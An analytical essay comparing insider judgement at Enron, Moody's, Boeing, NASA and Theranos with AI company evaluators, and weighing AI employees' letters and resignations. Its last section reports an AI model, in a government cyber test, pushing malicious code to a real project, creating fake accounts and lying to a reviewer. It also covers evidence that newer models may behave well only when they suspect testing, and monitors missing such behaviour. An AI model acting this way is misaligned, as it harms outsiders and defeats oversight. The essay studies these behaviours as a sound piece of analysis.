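Close colleagues can criticise one another in ways that outsiders can't. They know which tests the company skipped and why, and can object before anyone has signed the report. Managers may also listen more if they know the critic wants the company to succeed. They can dismiss a stranger as seeking attention or working for a competitor, but that is harder to believe of someone they have trusted for years. A friend of the boss may also be better at judging whether criticism will offend, and so be less constrained by unspoken rules.

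Research on auditors gives this some support. Bamber and Iyer point out that auditors need to know a client well to plan a good audit. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on auditors' objectivity. Auditors who identify with a client draw part of their sense of who they are from it. Other studies found that identification makes auditors less objective, so commitment presumably made them more objective. An evaluator can similarly care what happens to a company without feeling personally insulted when someone criticises it.

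Loyal people may also resist when a company pushes them too hard. The Smith School of Business describes research in which auditors who felt closer to a client were more sensitive to pressure from it. The more pressure auditors perceived, the less willing they were to accept the client's aggressive accounting. A manager who pressures a friend to approve a model could likewise make the friend more wary.

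Outsiders rarely see the criticism that ties between colleagues make possible. If a trusted evaluator persuades a manager to delay a release, the public may hear only that the model came out a month later than expected. If the manager goes ahead anyway and the evaluator keeps quiet out of loyalty, the public may never learn that anyone objected.

Ties to people outside the company may be the most useful, because they can help evaluators in the way professional identity helped auditors. An evaluator who expects respected researchers elsewhere to read a report has a reason to make it rigorous, whatever colleagues prefer. The quarrel between Anthropic and parts of the safety community could weaken that influence, since people care less about the opinion of a group they see as hostile.

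## What happened in other industries where insiders judged their own employer?

Inquiries and trials have made public the internal emails, test results and arguments of several organisations that failed badly. Employees or paid outsiders whose careers or savings depended on the work had judged whether it was sound. Unlike participants in most experiments, they had a lot to lose, and it later became clear whether they were right.

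### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding losses in partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. At the end of 2000, employees had 63% of the money in their main retirement plan in Enron shares, according to GAO's *Private Pensions* (2002). Employees couldn't exchange the shares Enron contributed for other investments until they were 50. But the Congressional Research Service calculated that employees had bought 89% of the plan's Enron shares voluntarily, as PLANSPONSOR's *Enron Hearings to Consider Enron Impact* (2002) reported.

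Enron's shares traded above $80 in January 2001 and below 70 cents a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. An employee with $100,000 in Enron's 401(k) plan and the average 63% of it in company shares would have seen those shares fall in value from $63,000 to about $550. Employees who suspected a collapse would have sold what they could, so most probably believed in the company. Perrotta (2002), an Enron employee, told the Senate that staff had felt "great optimism, security, and confidence about the company's future".

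Most of Enron's roughly 20,000 employees never saw the partnerships' accounts, but even some who did were calm about them. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president and former auditor, joined Fastow's team in June 2001 to review assets that Enron might sell. Enron had protected some of these assets against losses through entities called Raptors, but the Raptors could pay only out of Enron's own stock. They owed Enron more than $700 million, and no outside investor would bear the loss. Watkins told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that colleagues explained this "with no concern in their voice", and that most assumed some accounting rule allowed it.

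Their calm may have come from wishful thinking, or from ordinary trust in the auditors, who had approved the arrangement. Fear also kept people quiet. Watkins said the partnerships were "like an off-limits topic", in testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Watkins Depicts Fear at Enron*. She thought she would lose her job if she confronted Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, so she waited until Skilling resigned that August and then wrote anonymously to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. When Fastow found out, he tried to have her fired. Lay ordered an investigation but gave it to a law firm that had worked on many of the deals, with instructions not to second-guess the accounting. The firm reported that the deals had "bad cosmetics".

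Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, received large fees from Enron, though American rules barred its auditors from owning shares in a client. In February 2001 Andersen's leaders discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). The magazine CFO reported that Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, later dismissed the idea that the money had mattered, because Enron brought in less than 1% of the firm's fees. That is a fair point about the firm as a whole, but David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, had far more to lose than the average partner if Enron left.

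One Andersen accountant, Carl Bass, did object. He worked in a unit that advised the firm's other auditors, and from 1999 he sent emails questioning the partnerships and Enron's use of its own stock to back contracts. Enron executives complained about him to Duncan, and Andersen reassigned him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Bass had the same employer as Duncan but didn't depend on Enron's account. That may have helped him see the problem, or he may have been a stricter accountant.

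Enron's board commissioned a report that criticised Andersen, the company's auditor, for failing in its professional duties. Andersen called the report "a self-review" meant to shift the blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The board and Andersen each had an obvious interest in blaming the other. Andersen's approval had reassured Enron's staff, and Andersen's bosses believed they had the risk under control, so nobody with the power to stop the deals saw a need to stop them.

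### The credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it, and the issuer usually pays them to do so. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they charged up to $135,000 to rate a security backed by mortgages and up to $750,000 to rate a collateralised debt obligation, which bundles many debts into new securities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011), in *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis*, found that the agencies later downgraded to junk more than 90% of the top ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. In internal emails, staff wrote that the ratings would not "hold".

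Rating agencies cut a security to junk when they expect trouble, which may not lead to losses. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracked mortgage-backed securities up to 2013 and found that those with top ratings had lost only 2.3% on average. Many of the original ratings may therefore have been less wrong than they seemed after the later cuts, although CDOs built from the riskiest mortgages did far worse.

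Mark Froeba spent ten years as a lawyer rating CDOs at Moody's. In *Testimony of Mark Froeba* (2010), he said that analysts' worst fear changed from getting a rating wrong when he arrived in 1997 to losing business for the company by 2007. In 2000, Moody's had split from its parent to become a separate listed company, and its senior managers had begun to receive options on its shares. According to Froeba, analysts who cooperated got better reviews, bonuses and share grants, and bankers could ask Moody's to keep a particular analyst off their deals.

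Moody's also changed which analysts did the rating. Froeba cites a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that one manager, Brian Clarkson, quadrupled the company's market share in mortgage securities by firing or transferring nearly all the analysts who rated them. The replacements were willing to use a new method, so the team's ratings changed partly because Moody's had selected different people.

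In an anonymous staff survey, junior analysts complained of something they wouldn't say openly, that the pursuit of market share was getting in the way of accurate ratings. Clarkson visited teams to assure them that this was untrue, but by Froeba's account management did nothing about the causes of their complaints.

*Statement Of Eric Kolchinsky* (Kolchinsky, 2010) is another critical account from inside Moody's. Kolchinsky was in charge of rating CDOs backed by subprime mortgages for most of 2007. He told the crisis inquiry that his pay and his future at the firm had depended on market share, according to the International Business Times' *Moody's analysts felt bullied to give rosy ratings*. Kolchinsky and Froeba both had reasons to be hostile. Moody's had suspended Kolchinsky after he reported what he believed was a breach of securities law, and Froeba worked for a firm that gave advice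 on CDOs. The International Business Times also reported that Clarkson told the inquiry the integrity of Moody's analysts was beyond dispute. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive, said Moody's had noticed lending standards slipping, published warnings and taken the decline into account in its ratings, according to National Mortgage News.

Stock options were probably not the main cause. Standard & Poor's had belonged to the same listed publisher for decades and went through no such change in 2000, yet it made similar mistakes. Rating complex securities had itself become a much more tempting business. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes the inquiry's chairman as saying that Moody's revenue from this work grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007.

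Froeba argued that ratings stayed accurate wherever Moody's faced no competition. His example was securities built from company loans, most of which held up through the crisis. He led the team that rated them, so he may be biased in its favor. His team also had decades of data on company loan defaults, whereas analysts of mortgage securities had no recent example of a nationwide fall in house prices. Better data may explain the difference just as well as the lack of competition does.

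### Analysts who went to work for the companies they rated

An analyst who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, even without owning its shares. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same company. Suppose two agencies both give a bank the sixth-highest grade. A year later, the first agency has raised its rating to the fifth-highest grade and the second hasn't changed its rating. The first agency's analyst then takes a job at the bank. The second agency's rating shows roughly what the first agency's would have been without the prospect of a job.

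Analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings before they moved. They didn't inflate their ratings of other companies they covered, so general leniency doesn't explain the difference. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' creditworthiness, judged by market prices. An analyst might have sincerely admired a company, and both rated it highly and wanted to work there because of that. But the distortion would make the rating less useful to investors whether it came from admiration or ambition.

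The prospect of a job can also make analysts more careful. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, linked analysts' careers to their ratings of mortgage-backed and similar securities. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate when their chances of being hired rose. An analyst years away from a move has a reason to build a reputation for good judgement. But Kempf also found, as ProMarket notes, that in their last year at Moody's, analysts began to do worse at rating the securities of the bank they were about to join.

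Together, the two studies suggest that a general hope of being hired improves judgement, while a particular job offer harms it. In AI, this matters most for outside evaluators. A researcher at a government institute who might one day join any of several AI companies has good reason to be accurate. A review of one company's model deserves more suspicion if that company is already interviewing the researcher who wrote it.

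### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve much of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers. They were supposed to judge designs impartially for the FAA, but Boeing paid their wages and decided their promotions. Their position was closer to that of an AI company's safety evaluators than that of anyone at Enron or Moody's.

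The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in its final report on the 737 MAX, described a November 2016 survey that Boeing gave to its engineers who approved aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Pressure doesn't always lead to a wrong approval, and the survey was not specifically about MCAS. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. Even so, Boeing knew two years before the first crash that many of these engineers felt pressured.

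Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA also knew that the program could be dangerous. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the program activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee reported that four of these engineers knew about the session, and it found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 another of them asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the program. Boeing kept the design, even though one faulty sensor could trigger it.

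Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Engineers would not have paid any of this themselves, but one who insisted on a redesign would have faced angry managers and a late programme.

The FAA's staff also misjudged the risk, although they had no stake in Boeing. After the first crash, they estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

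People still disagree about how much the system of delegated approval was to blame. A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and helped make American aviation safe. Another expert panel, reporting to the FAA in February 2024, found that Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to punish these engineers, but could still do so through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

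### *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

NASA is a government agency, so its managers had no shares in it. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, was publicly traded and wanted to keep NASA's business. The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers talked among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The managers then approved the launch. A presidential commission concluded that they had overruled their engineers "to accommodate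 a major customer".

The engineers had good evidence but presented it badly. They emphasised flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and some of that damage had happened in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission looked at all the flights:

| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

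If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. Nobody showed this comparison to the people deciding whether to launch. The engineers might have persuaded them with a clearer chart, without needing more courage.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

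The shuttle flew 135 times, and two were lost. The expected number of losses was 1.35 by the engineers' estimate of the risk, while by the managers' estimate the chance of losing two or more was about one in a million. But the 24 safe flights before the *Challenger* disaster could not have settled the argument, because the chance of that many safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began undecided would have moved only slightly towards the managers' view.

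Feynman suspected that managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure money from Congress, or else were badly out of touch with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the records and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that engineers and managers had together learned to accept the damage. She called this process the normalisation of deviance, and it went roughly like this:

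1. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.
2. They analysed it, decided that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and recommended flying again.
3. The next flights returned safely, so damage of that size became normal.
4. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

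Engineers were reassured that hot gas had eroded only a third of the way through an O-ring, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

Vaughan's account makes it harder to divide NASA into honest engineers and reckless managers, because the engineers who objected the night before the launch had helped to approve earlier flights with damaged seals. It also raises doubt about whether good intentions are enough, since people can follow every procedure and still come to accept a risk that would have horrified them at the start. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, to damage from insulating foam. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA staff had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

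### Theranos

At Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz were among the most junior employees, but they did what senior people at the other organisations had not. They both joined in 2013, soon after leaving university. Investors valued the company at $9 billion in 2014 because its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run many tests on a few drops of blood. Shultz's grandfather George, a former secretary of state, sat on the board and was fond of Holmes.

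Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung both worked with samples for which they already knew the right answer. *Bad Blood* (Carreyrou, 2018) reports that Theranos told staff its syphilis test caught 95% of infections. When the company tested its devices on samples that included 66 known positives, they detected 65% of the positives in one run and 80% in another. Cheung also saw colleagues throw out inconvenient results until the remaining ones passed.

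Shultz complained to Holmes in April 2014, got a contemptuous reply from her deputy and resigned. Cheung left around the same time. Shultz also wrote to New York State's health department under a false name, and both later spoke to Carreyrou. Theranos sent lawyers to confront Shultz at his grandfather's house, and his family spent more than $400,000 on his defence. His grandfather sided with Holmes at first. Theranos also threatened Cheung with legal action. She reported the company to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, and inspectors found that Theranos's laboratory put patients in immediate danger. Theranos closed in 2018, and in 2022 juries convicted Holmes and her deputy of fraud.

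Neither of them had worked there full-time for a year, so on a typical vesting schedule none of their options would have vested, and both were young enough to start again elsewhere. More experienced colleagues also had doubts but mostly left quietly. The laboratory's director, for instance, resigned in 2014 and later testified against Holmes at her trial. The board included several famous former officials and generals who held shares or options in the company and relied largely on what Holmes told them.

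### Money, pressure and feedback

| Who judged | Money at stake | Social pressure | Feedback before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's staff | Jobs, and retirement savings in its shares | Partnerships were a forbidden subject | Misleading at first, but the share price fell through most of 2001 |
| Andersen's auditors | Enron's fees, but no shares | Enron complained about a critic | Little, beyond their own specialist's objections |
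| Moody's analysts | Pay, share grants and future jobs | Bankers' complaints and threats of dismissal | Poor while house prices rose |
| Boeing's engineers | Wages and promotion | Deadlines and managers' displeasure | A clear warning from a simulator, which few people saw |
| NASA and Thiokol | A contract for Thiokol, no shares in NASA | An impatient customer and a launch schedule | Damaged seals, but every crew came home |
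| Theranos's junior staff | Jobs, unvested options and legal bills | Family, secrecy and lawyers | Fast and clear, from samples with known answers |

People can misjudge their employer or client without owning its shares. The NASA managers who approved the *Challenger* launch had none, and neither did Andersen's auditors. In the company-valuation experiment, agents on a flat fee were biased too. But these cases can't establish that shares are harmless, because they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of owning them. At Moody's, options may have made managers keener to win business, even if competition would have pushed them the same way.

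Enron also weakens a common argument for giving employees shares, that people watch a company more carefully when their own money is at risk. Its staff had most of their retirement savings in the company and kept buying shares. Owning shares gives employees a reason to look for trouble, but not the access to accounts or the training needed to find it, and it makes finding trouble more painful.

People close to the work usually had the important facts first. Thiokol's engineers had handled the damaged seals, and Boeing's test pilot had struggled to control the aircraft in a simulator. But many of those closest to the danger had stopped noticing it. Enron's finance staff could explain the Raptors without alarm, and Thiokol's engineers had accepted several years of damage. The people who did notice often had the right training and had either arrived recently or worked in another team. Watkins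 had been in Fastow's group for about two months, Bass advised other auditors, and Shultz and Cheung were in their first jobs. Their training mattered as well as their newness, since new employees at Google made more optimistic bets than experienced ones. Shultz and Cheung could check their employer's claims against a known answer, and Watkins knew the accounting rules.

An AI company could use this by having a qualified evaluator from another team read a safety report before hearing the people who wrote it explain why each odd result is nothing to worry about. The explanations might be right, but an evaluator who hears them first will find it harder to notice what they leave out.

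### Cases chosen in hindsight

All of these cases are famous because something went badly wrong. Investigators then searched the records for warnings, and in a large organisation someone has nearly always given one. For example, imagine a set of 1,000 risky projects, where an employee objects to 300. If 5% of those 300 fail, compared with 1% of the other 700, there will be 22 failures. Investigators would find an ignored warning in 15 of them, about two-thirds, and would probably conclude that managers should have listened. The warnings in this example are useful, since the projects that drew one were five times as likely to fail. But a manager who stopped all 300 would have stopped 285 that would have succeeded.

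The cases also leave out companies whose insiders judged well. In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the new Citicorp tower in New York, calculated that a severe storm could bring it down. He risked losing his reputation and perhaps his firm, but he told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night. The public learned of it only in 1995, from an article in the *New Yorker*. Some engineers have since argued that the tower was never in such danger. Because the joints were repaired, nobody could learn from a later storm whether the original tower would have fallen. An AI company that delays a dangerous model will have the same difficulty proving that the delay was justified.

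A fair test would count the good and bad judgements of insiders across many companies, including those where nothing went wrong. Confidential reports of near misses in aviation come closer to that than any inquiry into a crash. The studies by Cornaggia and colleagues and by Kempf are also more reliable than the five stories, because they compare many analysts who weren't selected for having failed. The stories are better at showing how a sensible person ends up approving something dangerous, but they can't show how often that happens.

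### How AI companies differ

Leaders of AI companies talk openly about catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of Enron and Theranos gave no similar warning, and NASA's managers thought disaster almost impossible, though Feynman found that its engineers thought it much more likely. At some AI companies, leaders may worry more than their staff do, if the OpenAI employee who thought most colleagues did not take existential risk seriously was right.

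This openness should make it easier for employees to raise the subject, but it may not help them criticise a particular decision. A chief executive can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that the company's next model is safe to release, and an evaluator who disputes the second belief is still contradicting the boss. Frequent talk of disaster may also stop alarming people, much as damaged O-rings stopped alarming engineers.

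Enron and Theranos were frauds, so employees who spoke up could point to an accounting rule or a failed laboratory check. AI evaluators seldom have such firm standards. Their position is closer to that of Thiokol's engineers, who had worrying data but no agreed threshold, and a customer waiting. Normalisation is a particular danger when companies release models every few months. If one model occasionally deceives users in tests but causes no harm after release, evaluators may treat the same behaviour in its more capable successor as a known issue.

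Outsiders can check some claims by AI companies much more easily than they could have checked Andersen's or Boeing's. Anyone can try to get round a released model's safeguards, and researchers who succeed can publish the result the same day, whereas airline passengers had no way to test MCAS. But outsiders usually can't examine a model before its release or while only the company's own staff are using it, and they don't know which tests the company decided not to run.

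Employees of AI developers also have far more money at stake. Enron's employees lost about $1 billion of retirement savings, according to the Opportunity Institute's *After Enron*, or roughly $50,000 each. When Anthropic listed, its employees held an average of $44 million. On the other hand, an engineer who challenged management at Thiokol in rural Utah had few other places to work. Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, was shunned by colleagues after he testified and soon left. An experienced AI researcher who resigns in protest can usually find another well-paid job within weeks, though often at a company with the same incentives.

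## What have AI employees said about their employers, and how much weight does it deserve?

The public learned what Thiokol's engineers had argued only after *Challenger* broke apart. AI employees have made many of their warnings public in advance, through open letters, resignation statements and posts written while they were still employed. Some gave up money or risked their jobs to do it, while others signed letters that their chief executive also signed.

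### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems that they don't have to tell the public, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling it either. Laws protecting whistleblowers were little help, because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to:

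- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics through their vested equity;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let employees raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

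Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees and two former ones signed anonymously. The other five gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. Google DeepMind's managers, unlike OpenAI's, had no power to stop a critic from selling vested shares.

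An outsider can't tell whether an anonymous signatory trains models or manages offices, or how much equity they own. But readers need to take little in the letter on trust, because anyone could check what whistleblower laws cover, and Vox had published some of OpenAI's exit documents two weeks earlier. The signatories also did not accuse any company of a particular safety failure.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was a much larger letter. It had 1,134 signatures when SiliconANGLE reported on it that day (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*,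 2026). They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and their companies endorsed it. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A junior researcher at Anthropic who signed was therefore agreeing with the chief executive, and may have found it more awkward to refuse.

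The request also suited the companies better than a demand that they act alone would have, because a company that slows down by itself falls behind its rivals. Still, more than a thousand signatories asked for the means to bring about a coordinated slowdown, which would probably make their shares less valuable. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common inside these companies. It provides little evidence about whether any of them takes adequate precautions, because employees who trusted their own company and feared its rivals could also sign.

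### Three resignations

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He posted this on 17 May, six days before OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, so he may have thought his own was at risk. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, so managers could have answered that complaint with figures.

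By the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, which gave him a reason to want OpenAI to look careless. But someone who sincerely thought OpenAI careless would also look for a more careful company where he could do the same work, so the move is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern.

Mrinank Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, which developed defences against the misuse of AI. He resigned in February 2026 and published his resignation letter to colleagues. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

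On a standard four-year schedule, someone who joined in 2023 would have owned at least half of their first equity grant by February 2026, so Sharma probably still had a financial interest in Anthropic. His letter named no decision that he thought wrong, so it was unlikely to hurt the share price. He planned to study poetry, so he probably wasn't trying to help a new employer. The letter is believable as an account of how he felt, but outsiders can't tell from it whether any of Anthropic's precautions were weak.

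Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and had been at Anthropic for four months after working at OpenAI. The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) puts his time at Anthropic at three years, but that figure includes his time at OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and said he was leaving the industry.

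Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, as he told Axios. The firm Hill estimates that Anthropic employees hired in 2026 each hold about $7.5 million to $15 million in equity at the listing price. If Coxon's grant was typical, and an eighth of it would have vested after six months, staying two more months would have brought him $0.9 million to $1.9 million at that price. Few people would give up that much to spread a warning they didn't believe.

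But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so in future. Much of his case was an argument about incentives that an outsider could have made. He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. An outsider could also have argued, as he did, that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

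As a witness, Coxon mainly reported that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that models often detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. Other people have since been able to check both claims.

### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models reliably act as people intend), wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Lichtenberg reported that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon, and that Benton called his account "broadly accurate".

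All three still worked at Anthropic, which went public ten weeks later. Their agreement makes it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disappointed newcomer who had misread his colleagues. But Hubinger's claims deserve different weights. The 10% is a personal estimate about something that has never happened, and Huamani notes that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. The claim that there is no plan is harder to explain as marketing, because it would not reassure customers or investors. Outsiders learn little from the claim that Anthropic was trying its best, because a loyal employee would say so whether or not it was true.

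Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about working at Anthropic. Their posts were mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so they don't show whether Anthropic's present precautions are adequate.

### Two accounts of one incident

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's judgement of its own model with anyone else's, but an incident in July 2026 made this possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

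In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project on the code-sharing site GitHub. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 set up a fake account to vouch for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model explained away problems found by a human reviewer as an "honest mistake" while trying to put the malicious code back. The project's developer never accepted the code. AISI (2026) found that the incident had caused no real-world harm but still called it serious.

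On 23 October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The table compares their judgements, using the summary of Anthropic's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic | AISI |
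|---|---|---|
| How dishonest was Mythos 5? | "A severe form of dishonesty", beyond anything in earlier incidents | It justified the attack with invalid claims that the target was simulated |
| How far did it exceed its task? | Somewhat less than in an earlier incident, because it tried permitted methods first | It kept attacking even with strong evidence that the target was a real person |
| Why do newer models behave better? | Better training may have helped | They may have realised that they were being tested |

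Anthropic criticized the lies more harshly than AISI did, writing that it had never seen a model use this kind of social engineering on real people in any earlier incident or internal test. AISI focused more on the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to attack.

Anthropic was milder about the overreach, partly because AISI's faulty instructions had made success by permitted methods "very difficult, if not impossible". That excuse helps the company by shifting some of the blame to AISI, but it is reasonable, because AISI had acknowledged in August that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

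Anthropic's view of its newer models was also more favourable. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. AISI concluded that it could not tell how much of this improvement was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't.

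The two analyses seem to contradict each other on whether Mythos 5 is less likely to attack when reminded that real people are involved. Anthropic replayed the incident from early points, and Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people, the rate fell to 13%. AISI added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, including that the developer was a real person, and Mythos 5 carried on attacking in every run. In three of 25 further runs, it carried on despite a section in the notes telling it not to attack.

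The two organisations had restarted the model at different moments. Anthropic's 13% comes from before the attack began, while AISI restarted Mythos 5 when it was about to submit the malicious code. Anthropic's replays from the middle or end of the attack gave results much like AISI's, with the model stopping in 2% of them, or 5% with the edits. Someone who read only the 13% figure would think that Mythos 5 responds well to signs of harm, while AISI's figure alone would suggest that it ignores them. A company could give readers the first impression by publishing only accurate numbers, although Anthropic published both results.

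Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on Fable 5, one of its publicly released models, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic had earlier concluded that another of its monitors would probably have missed a related incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look innocent.

The harsh words about dishonesty are some evidence that Anthropic's staff can judge their own product severely. But AISI had disclosed the incident on 4 August, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret, and candour may have been the best way to protect its reputation. AISI also had a reputation to protect, since the attack had come from its own test. The two accounts were not fully independent either, because the researchers shared and discussed their findings. AISI has passed the transcripts to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a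 separate review.

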